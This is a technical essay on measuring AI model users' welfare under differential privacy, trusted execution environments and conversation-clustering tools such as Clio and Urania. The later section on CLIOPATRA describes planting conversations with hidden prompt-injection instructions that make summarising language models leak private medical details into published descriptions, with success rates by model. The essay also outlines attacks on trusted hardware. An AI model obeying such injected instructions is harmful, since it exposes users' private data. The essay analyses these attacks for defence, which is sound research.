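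A welfare study that combined minutes of late-night use with counts of distressing conversations would face the same problem, but the solution might work less well. It works for travel because people who cycle an extreme amount rarely fly an extreme amount too. Heavy night-time use, low mood and isolation may well occur in the same people, whose reports would then hit the bound more often. Google also chose the scaling values using travel data it already held on its servers. A welfare study would have to estimate them privately, which would use some of its privacy budget.

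### One task under two privacy models

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, offers a rare comparison between local and central DP on the same task, which is finding new words that many people type.

*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the older method of finding new words, which builds them one character at a time. If many phones report a word beginning with "COV", the server asks other phones which character comes next, and each phone randomises its answer. Every step needs a fresh group of 500,000 users, and two passes of 15 steps used 15 million. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes the replacement. Phones upload encrypted words to sealed hardware. The hardware limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts the words, adds noise once and releases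 only the common ones.

| | Local DP | Central DP in sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| ε if the operator tries to read individual reports | 10 per device per day | ln 3 (about 1.1) per device per week, if the hardware is secure |
| Time | Weeks | Two days for Indonesian |
| Reported result | Words making up 16.8% of the unknown words typed in US English | 3,600 missing Indonesian words |

An ε of 10 a day adds up to 70 over a week, whereas an ε of ln 3 limits the change in an observer's odds to a factor of three. The older method had a better guarantee against anyone who saw only the combined results, with an ε of 0.315. But that figure covered a single word, and a user could contribute 60 words, which brings the total ε to about 19 under basic composition.

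The results are hard to compare because the languages and measures differ, but Van Overveldt and Ramage say that the old method often found no new words in languages with few users. Local DP has the same difficulty with rare harms. In the search for new words, central DP eased this difficulty by moving trust to the hardware makers.

### A public health precedent

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. If someone tested positive and reported it, the system warned people whose phones had been close by. The matching happened on the phones, so health authorities could not see how many warnings had appeared.

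Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how the companies counted the warnings. Each participating phone randomly flipped about 1 in 3,000 of the bits in its answers, which corresponds to a local ε of 8, and split the result between two servers. In the US, the National Cancer Institute and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group each ran one. With 100,000 phones, the noise in each count had a standard deviation of about 6, and the published total had an ε below 0.84 at a δ of 1 in 100,000. For the 10 million devices in the running example, the same flipping would add noise with a standard deviation of about 58 people, roughly half the sampling error.

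Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, used these counts to estimate how many infections the warnings prevented. They multiplied five numbers for each day and virus variant. The averages for the Omicron wave show how this works:

- Phones showed about 899,000 warnings.
- About 2.2% of the warnings reached people who were infected.
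- An estimated 56% of those people quarantined.
- Quarantine came early enough to prevent 53% of the infections they would have passed on.
- Each prevented infection would have started a chain of about 7 cases.

The product is about 41,000 cases. Their day-by-day calculation for the whole year from March 2021 gave 64,000, with a range of 35,000 to 92,000. The figure for infections that warned users would have passed on directly was 8,700.

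The range comes almost entirely from the quarantine rate, which Elder and colleagues varied from 30% to 80%. The phones could count warnings but not what people did about them, so the 56% quarantine rate came from a voluntary online survey. Its respondents were more likely to be young, white and non-Hispanic than the state's population. The model also assumes that everyone who quarantined did so because of the warning. Private counting worked, but estimating the effect on health still required a survey and assumptions about what people would have done without the warnings.

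The privacy protections caused other problems. Counts below 100 were unreliable. The totals contained no demographic information, so Elder and colleagues couldn't tell whether the system served some groups better than others. They also couldn't easily distinguish one person who received three warnings from three people who received one each. Software errors were hard to find too because, as Geoghegan (2022) explains in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, corrupted intermediate results looked just like valid ones by design. A full test required two phones to simulate an exposure, servers from at least three organisations, and special software with the random noise switched off.

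### Which devices report

The Washington totals include only people who had switched on the warnings and then agreed to share statistics. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) separates two stages at which a system like this misses people. The first is enrolment, which determines which devices can ever report and depends on the hardware, the software and the user's consent. Enrolled devices may still not report in a particular round, because participation depends on things like battery level and network connection.

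Bian and colleagues measured participation directly, using an early version of Mayfly under two sets of rules. For each set, the table shows the share of devices with the feature switched on that reported within a week.

| | Phone must be idle, charging and on WiFi | Phone must be idle |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 49.4% | 76.4% |
| US | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Finland | 40.6% | 82.1% |
| India | 19.8% | 63.9% |

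Suppose an assistant has 5 million users in India, of whom 0.20% are in distress, and 5 million in the US, of whom 0.10% are, so the true overall rate is 0.15%. Under the strict rules, American phones in the sample would outnumber Indian ones by more than two to one, and the measured rate would be 0.13%. The looser rules would give 0.146%.

Google eventually raised the overall weekly figure to 93% by making queries lighter and letting phones answer several at once. An earlier version that reached 84% had 83% more error per user than the final one. Waiting also helps, since phones with fast connections in Meta's test reported slightly sooner than phones with slow ones, but the gap shrank over the following days. However, a distress detector built on a language model would use far more power than a short database query, so its designers might have to bring back the rules about charging and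 WiFi.

The 93% also leaves out everyone lost at enrolment, because it is a share of the phones that already had the feature switched on. The feature needed at least 1 GB of memory and a fairly recent version of Android. Bian and colleagues note that capable phones are more common among people of higher socioeconomic status. An assistant that runs a language model on the device needs a much more capable phone than Mayfly does. Some people also decline to take part, although strong privacy may persuade more of them to join. Elder and colleagues believe strong privacy contributed to the high uptake in Washington.

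### A harm that makes people leave

Differences between countries are fairly easy to correct, because the operator knows how many users it has in each and can give more weight to reports from underrepresented countries such as India. Correction is much harder when the thing being measured affects who reports. Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *FLOSS*, give the example of users who opt out because they are dissatisfied with the system. They prove that a model trained only on the remaining users is generally biased, no matter how many remain.

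In the running example, suppose an update to the assistant raises the number of people in distress from 15,000 to 25,000. Before their phones next report, 60% of the people in distress and 1% of everyone else stop using the assistant.

| | In distress | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 15,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.15% |
| After the update, everyone | 25,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.25% |
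| After the update, devices that still report | 10,000 | 9,885,250 | 0.10% |

Distress has risen by two thirds, but the published figure falls by a third. The update appears to have helped people.

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each report 1/p times, where p is the probability that a person like that would report. Here p is 0.4 for people in distress and 0.99 for others. Counting each distressed user 2.5 times restores the count from 10,000 to 25,000 and the estimate to 0.25%. A device could apply the weight itself, without revealing its user's group. Its largest possible contribution would rise from 1 to 2.5, so the noise under central DP at ε = 1 would rise from 1.4 people to 3.5, which is still negligible.

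It is difficult to find out that p is 0.4, because the operator would need to know how many people in distress stopped reporting, and that requires the private status of people whose devices no longer report. Morishita points out that, at the enrolment stage, the operator often has no individual information about people who never joined. The operator can instead adjust the weights until the reporting devices match known population totals, such as the share of users in each region or with each type of phone, but this corrects only the differences that those totals explain. If distressed people leave at the same rate in every region, weighting by region leaves the figure at 0.10%.

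Goetze and colleagues propose asking all users how satisfied they are and using the answers to estimate who opts out. They assume that a person's private data affect participation only through satisfaction. Because some people won't answer, the method also needs a recorded attribute, perhaps the phone's processing power, that is related to satisfaction but has no separate effect on participation. In simulations with many devices, the correction almost restored the accuracy of complete data. A welfare study would fit these assumptions poorly. Someone who is satisfied with the assistant might still leave because of distress, and a person who has deleted it will never see the question. The correction would also require the operator to collect more personal data, because the satisfaction answers would go to the server along with details about the user and the phone. *Asking the Crowd the Right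 Question* (2026), which studies a related correction, notes that the data cannot be used to check whether participation is unrelated to what is being measured.

Without such assumptions, the operator can only calculate upper and lower limits on the true prevalence. In the example, 114,750 devices have stopped reporting. The prevalence would be 0.10% if none of their users were in distress and 1.25% if all of them were. When a condition is this rare, losing about 1% of devices makes the range almost useless. At Mayfly's 93% coverage, a measured rate of 0.15% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.14% to 7.1%.

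Interviewing some of the people who left would narrow the range. In the example, 13% of them are in distress. If 1,000 chosen at random all agreed to an interview, and the interviews were accurate, the estimated prevalence would be about 0.25%, with a standard error of roughly 0.01 percentage points. But the operator would need permission to contact people after they stopped using the assistant, and those in the worst state might be the least likely to reply.

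## Processing private data in sealed hardware

A good distress detector may need a language model too large for many phones, and leaving those phones out would bias the result. The alternative is to upload the conversations and run the detector on a server, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operator then stores everyone's raw data but should be unable to read it.

### How a TEE keeps its operator out

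Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit. But an ordinary server has to decrypt data to compute with them, as Attoresi points out in *Confidential computing*, an explainer from the European Data Protection Supervisor. Anyone who controls the server can then read them.

*SNPGuard* (2024) describes how AMD's server processors close the gap with SEV-SNP, a technology that Google uses. It seals a virtual machine, a self-contained computer that runs as software on a larger server. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's data with a separate key before writing them to the memory chips, so someone who reads the memory from outside gets only scrambled data. The data are readable inside the processor, but access rules isolate them from everything else on the server, including the software that manages the virtual machines.

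Encryption and isolation alone would not stop the operator from loading a program that printed out everyone's conversations. Attestation guards against this. The processor computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the software in the virtual machine changes. It signs the fingerprint and a public encryption key created inside the virtual machine, using a key derived from secrets built into that chip. A phone can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with those of programs it accepts, and use the public key to encrypt its data so that only the sealed program can read it.

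A fingerprint is useful only if people can find out what the program behind it does. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original design of Google's system, in which the company publishes the source code and build instructions. Anyone can then compile the program and confirm that the fingerprint matches.

### From an upload to a published count

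*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes the version that Google has deployed. Suppose it had to produce the weekly count of users in distress, and each phone uploaded its user's conversations from that week.

A group of TEEs runs a key management service, which creates the encryption keys and holds the private ones in memory. Each phone receives a public key and an access policy. The policy lists the exact programs that may process the phone's upload, the ε and δ they must apply, and how many times they may use the upload.

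Before encrypting anything, the phone checks that the key service's software and the access policy both appear in a public transparency log, which is designed to make tampering detectable. The log lets outsiders inspect every policy that phones accept, even if they don't own a participating phone. Otherwise, the operator could show auditors a strict policy and send a lax one to a few targeted phones.

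The phone then encrypts the conversations, binds the policy to them and uploads the result to ordinary storage, after which it can go offline. Google's ordinary servers later start the processing TEEs and pass encrypted files between them, but the design doesn't require anyone to trust those servers. Each processing TEE must request a decryption key from the key service, which releases it only if the program's attestation matches the policy. Many TEEs each count part of the uploads, and a final one sums the partial counts, adds noise and releases only the noisy total.

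The key service also has to track the privacy budget. If the operator could repeat the count 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would cut the noise at ε = 1 from 1.4 people to 0.14 and reveal the exact count. To prevent this, the service releases the key to a final result only after recording that the uploads have been used. It keeps this record in the same memory as the decryption keys, so an operator who restarted the machines to erase the record would also lose access to the data.

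Keys expire, and once the service has erased a key, every stored copy of the uploads it protected becomes unreadable. This is better than asking the operator to delete files, but Cheu and colleagues describe it as a best-effort measure that outsiders can't verify, because a TEE has no reliable clock and takes the time from the operator's machines. If the operator set the clock far wrong, keys would appear to phones as expired or not yet valid, and the phones would stop uploading.

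### Letting a language model read each upload

To count distress, the system has to classify each conversation as showing distress or not. Cheu and colleagues classify uploads with Gemma, Google's family of open language models, running inside the TEE. The model reads one upload and answers a fixed question with a category, such as the topic or whether the user is frustrated. The software then resets the model completely so that one person's data cannot affect the next answer. The system adds the categories to the count, and no individual category or text leaves the sealed hardware.

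Google's Recorder app uses a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, running on AMD processors, to process a subset of transcripts from users who have switched on "Improve for everyone". The developers wanted to know whether people were recording notes to themselves, reminders or business meetings, and the system gave them a distribution of topics at ε = 1. Lagzdin and Ramage call this a user-level guarantee, but Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate privacy unit, so someone who uploads several transcripts gets weaker protection.

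For a welfare study, the main benefit of sealed hardware would be a better detector. In the running example, raising the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut false alarms from 99,850 to 9,985. Cheu and colleagues note that the smaller models on phones limit answer quality and can slow the device. Google plans to add graphics processors that support sealed computing, which would allow models with more than 20 billion parameters.

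The access policy leaves out the question the model is asked, because the DP guarantee holds for any question. A user who read the policy could confirm the value of ε but could not tell whether the operator was counting business meetings or signs of suicidal thoughts. Outsiders also can't check the classifier, because they can't see it.

### Automatic tuning of contribution bounds

Summing late-night minutes across users requires a limit on how much each user can add (a contribution bound), but the analyst may not know how many minutes are typical for a user because the data are sealed.

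Cheu and colleagues have the system set the bound from the data. It randomly sets aside a small share of the uploads and uses an estimate of the 83rd percentile of their values as the bound. It raises a candidate bound in small steps, counts the values below it, and adds noise to the count. It stops when the noisy count passes 83% of the sample size, a threshold that also has noise added. It then applies the bound to the remaining uploads and computes their total. The estimate must be differentially private too, because an attacker who mixed one person's upload with prepared fakes could otherwise learn about that person from the bound. Each upload is used either to estimate the bound or to compute the total, so the extra step does not increase the overall ε.

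The sample is large enough that the bound has at least a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. By the paper's formulas, about 5,000 uploads are enough to tune one bound at ε = 1, or 0.05% of the uploads in the running example. Cheu and colleagues chose the 83rd percentile because it keeps the required sample small when there is one bound to tune. They did not base the choice on whether the highest values matter to the analyst.

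The heaviest users might matter most in a welfare study. Suppose 95% of users spend 10 minutes a week talking to the assistant late at night and 5% spend 300 minutes, so the average is 24.5 minutes. Automatic tuning would cap the time counted for each user at about 10 minutes, and the published average would be about 10. If an update then doubled the heavy users' time to 600 minutes, the true average would rise to 39.5 minutes, but the published average would stay at about 10.

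The system lets an analyst with 10 million users avoid this by setting a generous bound by hand. With a bound of 600 minutes at ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 850 minutes, on a total of hundreds of millions of minutes. Tuning is more useful for small groups, where noise of that size could hide the result.

### Training models on encrypted uploads

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system from counting to training. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of adjustments to a shared model, and the TEEs do all the training. The access policy contains the full Python program that may run on the data, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. The program must make its results differentially private, and outsiders can read it to check whether it does.

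Many more devices contributed after the change. In training a Japanese language model for Gboard, the older system had 35.5 million devices available over 38 days but used data from only 8.5 million. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Phones rarely failed partway, because preparing an upload takes much less work than training. Moving a welfare study's detector off the phone could bring a similar benefit, although the data would still exclude people who had not agreed to take part.

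Training also used less of the privacy budget. The older system had to take whichever phones were available, so some could contribute more often than others. With all the uploads in storage, the program can space out the uses of each device's data evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, this reduced the maximum number of times one device's data could be used from eight to three, and increased the minimum gap between uses from 561 rounds to 1,822.

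In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model trained in the new way matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget three times smaller. They measure the budget in zero-concentrated DP, a different scale from ε. Under the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7, a smaller improvement than the factor of three suggests. The guarantee is still much weaker than that of a single count at ε = 1. The models were small, with at most 10 million parameters.

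### How the hardware can fail

Eichner and colleagues argue that the design divides trust between the chip maker and everyone who runs the system. A dishonest operator can't read the data unless the hardware has a flaw, and even then someone with access has to exploit it. This argument holds only if the chip maker and those who run the system are independent, which Cheu and colleagues state as an assumption.

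The assumption is reasonable for AMD and Google, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes commercial products of this kind as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators. Lagzdin and Ramage also hope to use Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in future. Google would then be both the chip maker and the operator for that part of the system.

Even a sealed machine gives off indirect signals, called side channels, such as the timing and length of its encrypted messages. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet protect against such leaks. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) lists six side channels that a hypothetical insider could use to get around the DP guarantee. For example, an extra category makes an encrypted table of counts longer, so the table's length could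 reveal that someone's upload added one. Google's code now defends against this by padding each message by a random amount. The paper proposes a defence for a second channel, memory use, and leaves the other four to future research.

Physical attacks are harder to defend against. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had disclosed three attacks on TEEs within weeks of each other. One extracted cryptographic keys from TEEs built on Intel and AMD chips by inspecting the traffic between processor and memory. In some cases these included secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one computation, because an attacker who has it can make an unprotected machine look sealed, and phones would then encrypt their data for a machine the attacker can read. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory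 Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack and says the company plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only method for extracting the secret that one generation of AMD server chips uses to derive its attestation keys.

Eichner and colleagues had also excluded physical attacks, reasoning that they demand great sophistication and have no known remedy. That may be acceptable if the threat is a curious employee or a remote hacker, but less so if it is the operator, who may own the building the machines are in. To address this, Google's SafetyCore system, described by Gascón and Raykova, keeps individual reports encrypted even inside the TEE and decrypts only their total. This approach can't protect a conversation that a language model has to read.

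### Whether this counts as centralizing data

Both of Google's systems store encrypted raw data from millions of people on the company's servers. Neither system qualifies as federated learning under the definition that researchers proposed in 2019, which requires raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition and proposes one that doesn't mention where the data are. The new definition is based on whether users control their data, which computations may use the data, and how the results are anonymised.

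The argument for this change is that where data is processed is a poor guide to how private it is. In early federated learning, the data stayed on the phone, but the updates could reveal private details to the server, and users could not check what the server did with them. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) adds that local processing describes only where a computation happens. An assistant on a laptop can still combine a user's email with their calendar, store what it infers, and reveal it later in a message. On this view, an encrypted upload that only one published program can open may be safer than a file on a phone that many programs can open. Chung and Badhe also warn that isolation and attestation do not show that a system is using data appropriately for the task. All of these researchers work at Google, which benefits from the wider definition.

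*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) takes a stricter view of end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient should be able to read. It recommends processing them on the device where possible, and argues that training shared models on them is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Users who chose an on-device assistant because their data would stay on the device have been given a similar promise, although their conversations with it are not messages of this kind.

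The strongest reason to keep data on the device is that a security failure there does less damage. An attacker who wants conversations from phones has to break into the phones, whereas one stolen attestation key might expose the uploads of millions of people. The damage is also smaller if phones run the detector themselves and upload only the answer. A failure would then expose 10 million yes/no answers, which is still serious, rather than everything those people told their assistants that week.

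"Without centralizing data" is therefore a misleading description of Google's design. It would be accurate to say only that the operator can't read the data as long as the hardware and its software remain secure. That would satisfy someone who only cares whether another person sees their conversations, but users may have other concerns. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of TEEs on 966 people, using imagined medical studies and smart-home devices. The best explanations improved understanding but hardly changed people's willingness to take part. Whichever explanation they read, only about a fifth were definitely willing. Many of their questions were about things a TEE can't settle, such as how long the data would be kept and whether the researchers would share them.

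A welfare study could expose less private data by running a small detector on every phone and uploading conversations only from volunteers. A larger model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) could then check the small detector's answers, much as Google proposes to check the summaries from its Recorder app. The study would still need clinician interviews.

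## Finding harms that no one listed in advance

Most of the methods described so far count something the analyst chose beforehand. With secure aggregation, the analyst must choose which numbers to add up before the devices send anything. The language model in Google's sealed hardware sorts each upload into fixed categories.

A count of users in distress would miss a harm that nobody had thought of. Suppose an update led an assistant to tell some users that they could skip doses of a prescribed medicine. Those users might feel fine, so the weekly count might not change. The first evidence would be in the text of their conversations.

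Gboard's search found words that no one had listed in advance, but it worked because people type the same word in the same way. Descriptions of the same harm vary widely, so a system that looks for new harms has to group texts by meaning.

### How Clio finds patterns

Anthropic built Clio, the tool behind its study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, to find patterns that its analysts had not thought to look for. It runs on conversations that Anthropic already holds on its servers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main stages:

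1. *Extract.* A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal information.
2. *Cluster.* Software converts each answer into an embedding and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. *Summarize.* A language model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit anything private.
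4. *Audit.* A language model rates how well each description protects privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

Clio then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy. Analysts can browse the groups' descriptions and sizes but never see the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, which could not be detected from any single conversation.

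Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote their own questions. Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations and published the results.

Anthropic warns against using these results to measure how common a harm is. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a fault, however small, in every one. The descriptions also tend to reflect the worst conversations in a group. The original accuracy tests covered only topics, so they don't show how well the tool judges a user's emotional state, which a welfare study would need.

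Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence. A welfare study could therefore use a tool like Clio to discover a harm, then a private count to measure how common it is. If a group called "Get advice on skipping medication" appeared one week, the analyst could turn it into a yes/no question for every device the next week.

### Why Clio's protections are heuristic

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's rich descriptions make it hard to apply formal guarantees such as DP or k-anonymity, a rule that each released record must match at least k people. They rely instead on several imperfect protections, expecting that one will catch what another misses. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final output, using a broad definition that included anything that could identify a 15-person business.

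These protections are heuristic because no one can prove a limit on what they let through. Three of them depend on a language model following instructions, and a new version of the model may follow them differently. The minimum group size doesn't depend on a model, but it protects a person only if the other members of the group are real, independent people. A test on ordinary conversations can't show what would happen if someone tried to defeat the system.

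### The CLIOPATRA attack

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to defeat it in *CLIOPATRA*. Their attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or social media, and wants to know which of 47 diseases is in the target's medical history. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and its minimum group size, and can send conversations to the assistant and read the published descriptions.

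The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that the clustering stage is likely to put them all in the same group. The planted text also contains hidden instructions (a prompt injection) that lead the language models to keep the private detail and repeat it in the group's description.

The minimum group size makes the attack more reliable. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations. If the target's conversation brings the group to 50, the system releases the group. Otherwise the system usually discards it, so a released group almost certainly contains the target's conversation.

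Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They wrote 100 artificial medical conversations and hid them one at a time among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. A language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The table shows how much better the attacker did when Clio ran on each company's models.

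| Models running Clio | Correct when the attacker always answers | Targets answered when the attacker may abstain | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |

The 39% for Claude includes some lucky guesses. The results with abstention are more worrying, because they show that the attacker can tell which answers to trust.

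The attack becomes much less effective as the number of real conversations grows, because the planted ones are less likely to be grouped with the target's. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share of targets whose disease the attacker could confidently name fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. In the largest test, the attacker did little better than guessing on average. But the attacker still learned the diseases of two of the 100 targets with certainty, which matters because a privacy guarantee has to cover every user.

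Annamalai and colleagues gave the automated auditor 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the highest possible rating, often because they contained no names or places. It treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless individually, although together they pointed to one person.

### Whether the attack would work in practice

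Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and get past human reviewers. Testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed.

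Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance. They also tested a version of the attack that disguises the disease as part of an innocent request, so that a human reviewer would see nothing wrong. With Claude models and 1,000 real conversations, the disguised version worked on 25 of the 100 targets, and the undisguised version worked on 26.

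Sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation would have a 0.1% chance of being included, however many conversations the attacker planted. But a weekly study that used conversations from all 10 million devices in the running example would not have this protection.

The privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted in *Research highlight*, calls the attack a clever new version of an old one, because researchers have known for decades that planted records can defeat k-anonymity. He adds that Clio might not need differential privacy if Anthropic restricted access to the results. He objects that Tamkin and colleagues presented the design as inherently private in any setting. Anthropic has since published the groups from its pilot, so restricted access no longer protects them.

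### Urania, a version with differential privacy

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a similar system, built by researchers at Google, that has a formal privacy guarantee. It first converts conversations to embeddings, as Clio does, and then limits what each conversation can contribute at every later stage.

A private clustering algorithm first chooses the centres of the groups, adding enough noise that no single conversation can move them much. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre and keeps the assignments secret. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.

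For each group that remains, a language model reads a sample of conversations and chooses at most five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. A language model then writes a summary using only those keywords. Because this step uses no conversations, it is post-processing and can't weaken the privacy guarantee. Instructions hidden in a conversation can change only that conversation's embedding and keywords, and the noise is already large enough to mask changes to both.

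The total ε is the sum of the values used to choose centres, count group members, count keywords and build the keyword list. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | Total ε | Topics found |
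|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting has an ε of 5, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to 148. At that setting, Urania missed more than 90% of topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest, because the noisy algorithm found fewer usable centres and placed many of them far from any conversation. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared. Small topics seem most likely to have disappeared, because a few conversations have little influence on where the centres go, and a new harm would start as a small topic.

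Urania did better in another test, where language models compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversation and preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, possibly because common keywords lead to shorter and more focused summaries. But when a model rated the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The comparison also gives little evidence of how well Urania describes rare topics, because most randomly chosen conversations are about common ones.

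The keyword list also makes it harder to discover harms, because someone has to write it in advance. If none of the 200 keywords relates to medicines or doses, no summary can mention skipped doses. Liu and colleagues also tried having a language model propose keywords from the private conversations, then keeping those that enough conversations shared. At the "low privacy" setting, this raised the share of topics found from 46% to 59%. But a word connected with a new harm would still need enough contributors to get onto the list.

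### How Urania withstands the attack

Google's own test of Urania's privacy was fairly weak. The test used an attack that barely worked even against the unprotected copy of Clio, so it can't show how much Urania's protection adds. The attack, reported in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. Its AUROC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio (0.50 is guessing).

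CLIOPATRA is a harder test, and Annamalai and colleagues made it even harder by using the list of possible diseases as Urania's keyword list. The table shows how often the attacker was right when it chose to answer.

| Models running the system | Urania at ε = 25 | Urania at ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |

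At ε = 25, the attacker was right less often with every model family than someone guessing from five known symptoms. Such guesses were right 53% of the time in the test with 100,000 conversations. Urania's noise sometimes puts an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker can no longer trust it. At ε = 50, the attack worked again, with perfect accuracy for the Qwen models.

An ε of 25 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 70 billion, so the formal guarantee at that level rules out almost nothing. Urania resisted one attack, but a better one might succeed. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers, and the comparison favours his employer's system, although the attack's success against Clio doesn't depend on the comparison.

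Urania's privacy unit is a single conversation. If someone had 20 conversations about the same illness in the period studied, their total ε at the "high privacy" setting would be 100 under basic composition. This matters for welfare because many harms develop over repeated conversations. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem. An on-device assistant could partly solve it by combining a user's week into one short description and submitting only that, so that the privacy unit would be one user's week. The descriptions would still need protection while the system grouped them, so Urania would have to run inside sealed hardware or something equivalent.

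### A new harm that affects 30 people

Neither Clio nor Urania releases small groups. Suppose that in one week, 30 of the 10 million users in the running example received the advice to skip doses, and each device reported a short label for the most serious problem it detected. The release rule determines whether the analyst ever sees the new label.

The simplest rule is a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 50 users, the system discards the label and the analyst learns nothing.

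A DP rule adds noise to the number of users who reported a label and releases the label only if the result exceeds a threshold τ. Because just listing a label could expose the only person who reported it, a label with one contributor must stay hidden except with probability δ. If each user reports one label and the system adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, this requires

τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

| Rule | Threshold | Outcome for 30 users |
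|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | 50 | Hidden |
| DP, with ε = 1 every week | About 21 | Released |
| DP, with ε = 1 shared over 52 weeks | About 1,040 | Hidden |

The DP rows use δ = 10⁻⁹ for each week. In the second row, the harm is just frequent enough for the system to reveal it, but only if all 30 devices detect it and describe it the same way. If ten devices wrote "skipping medication", ten wrote "missed doses" and ten wrote "stopping treatment early", the system would almost certainly hide all three labels. Grouping labels by meaning could combine them, but private grouping adds more noise. If the system sampled one device in 1,000 to guard against planted reports, it would probably include none of the 30.

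The threshold mainly delays the detection of a harm that spreads. If the number of affected users started at 30 and doubled every week, it would pass a threshold of 50 after one week and a threshold of 1,040 after six. A harm that stayed at 30 users would never appear, however serious it was.

Merging small categories into larger ones doesn't help much. Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to release, so the 30 users might be counted under "questions about medication". If 200,000 people asked such questions in a typical week, the weekly count would vary by about 440 by chance alone, so an extra 30 would go unnoticed.

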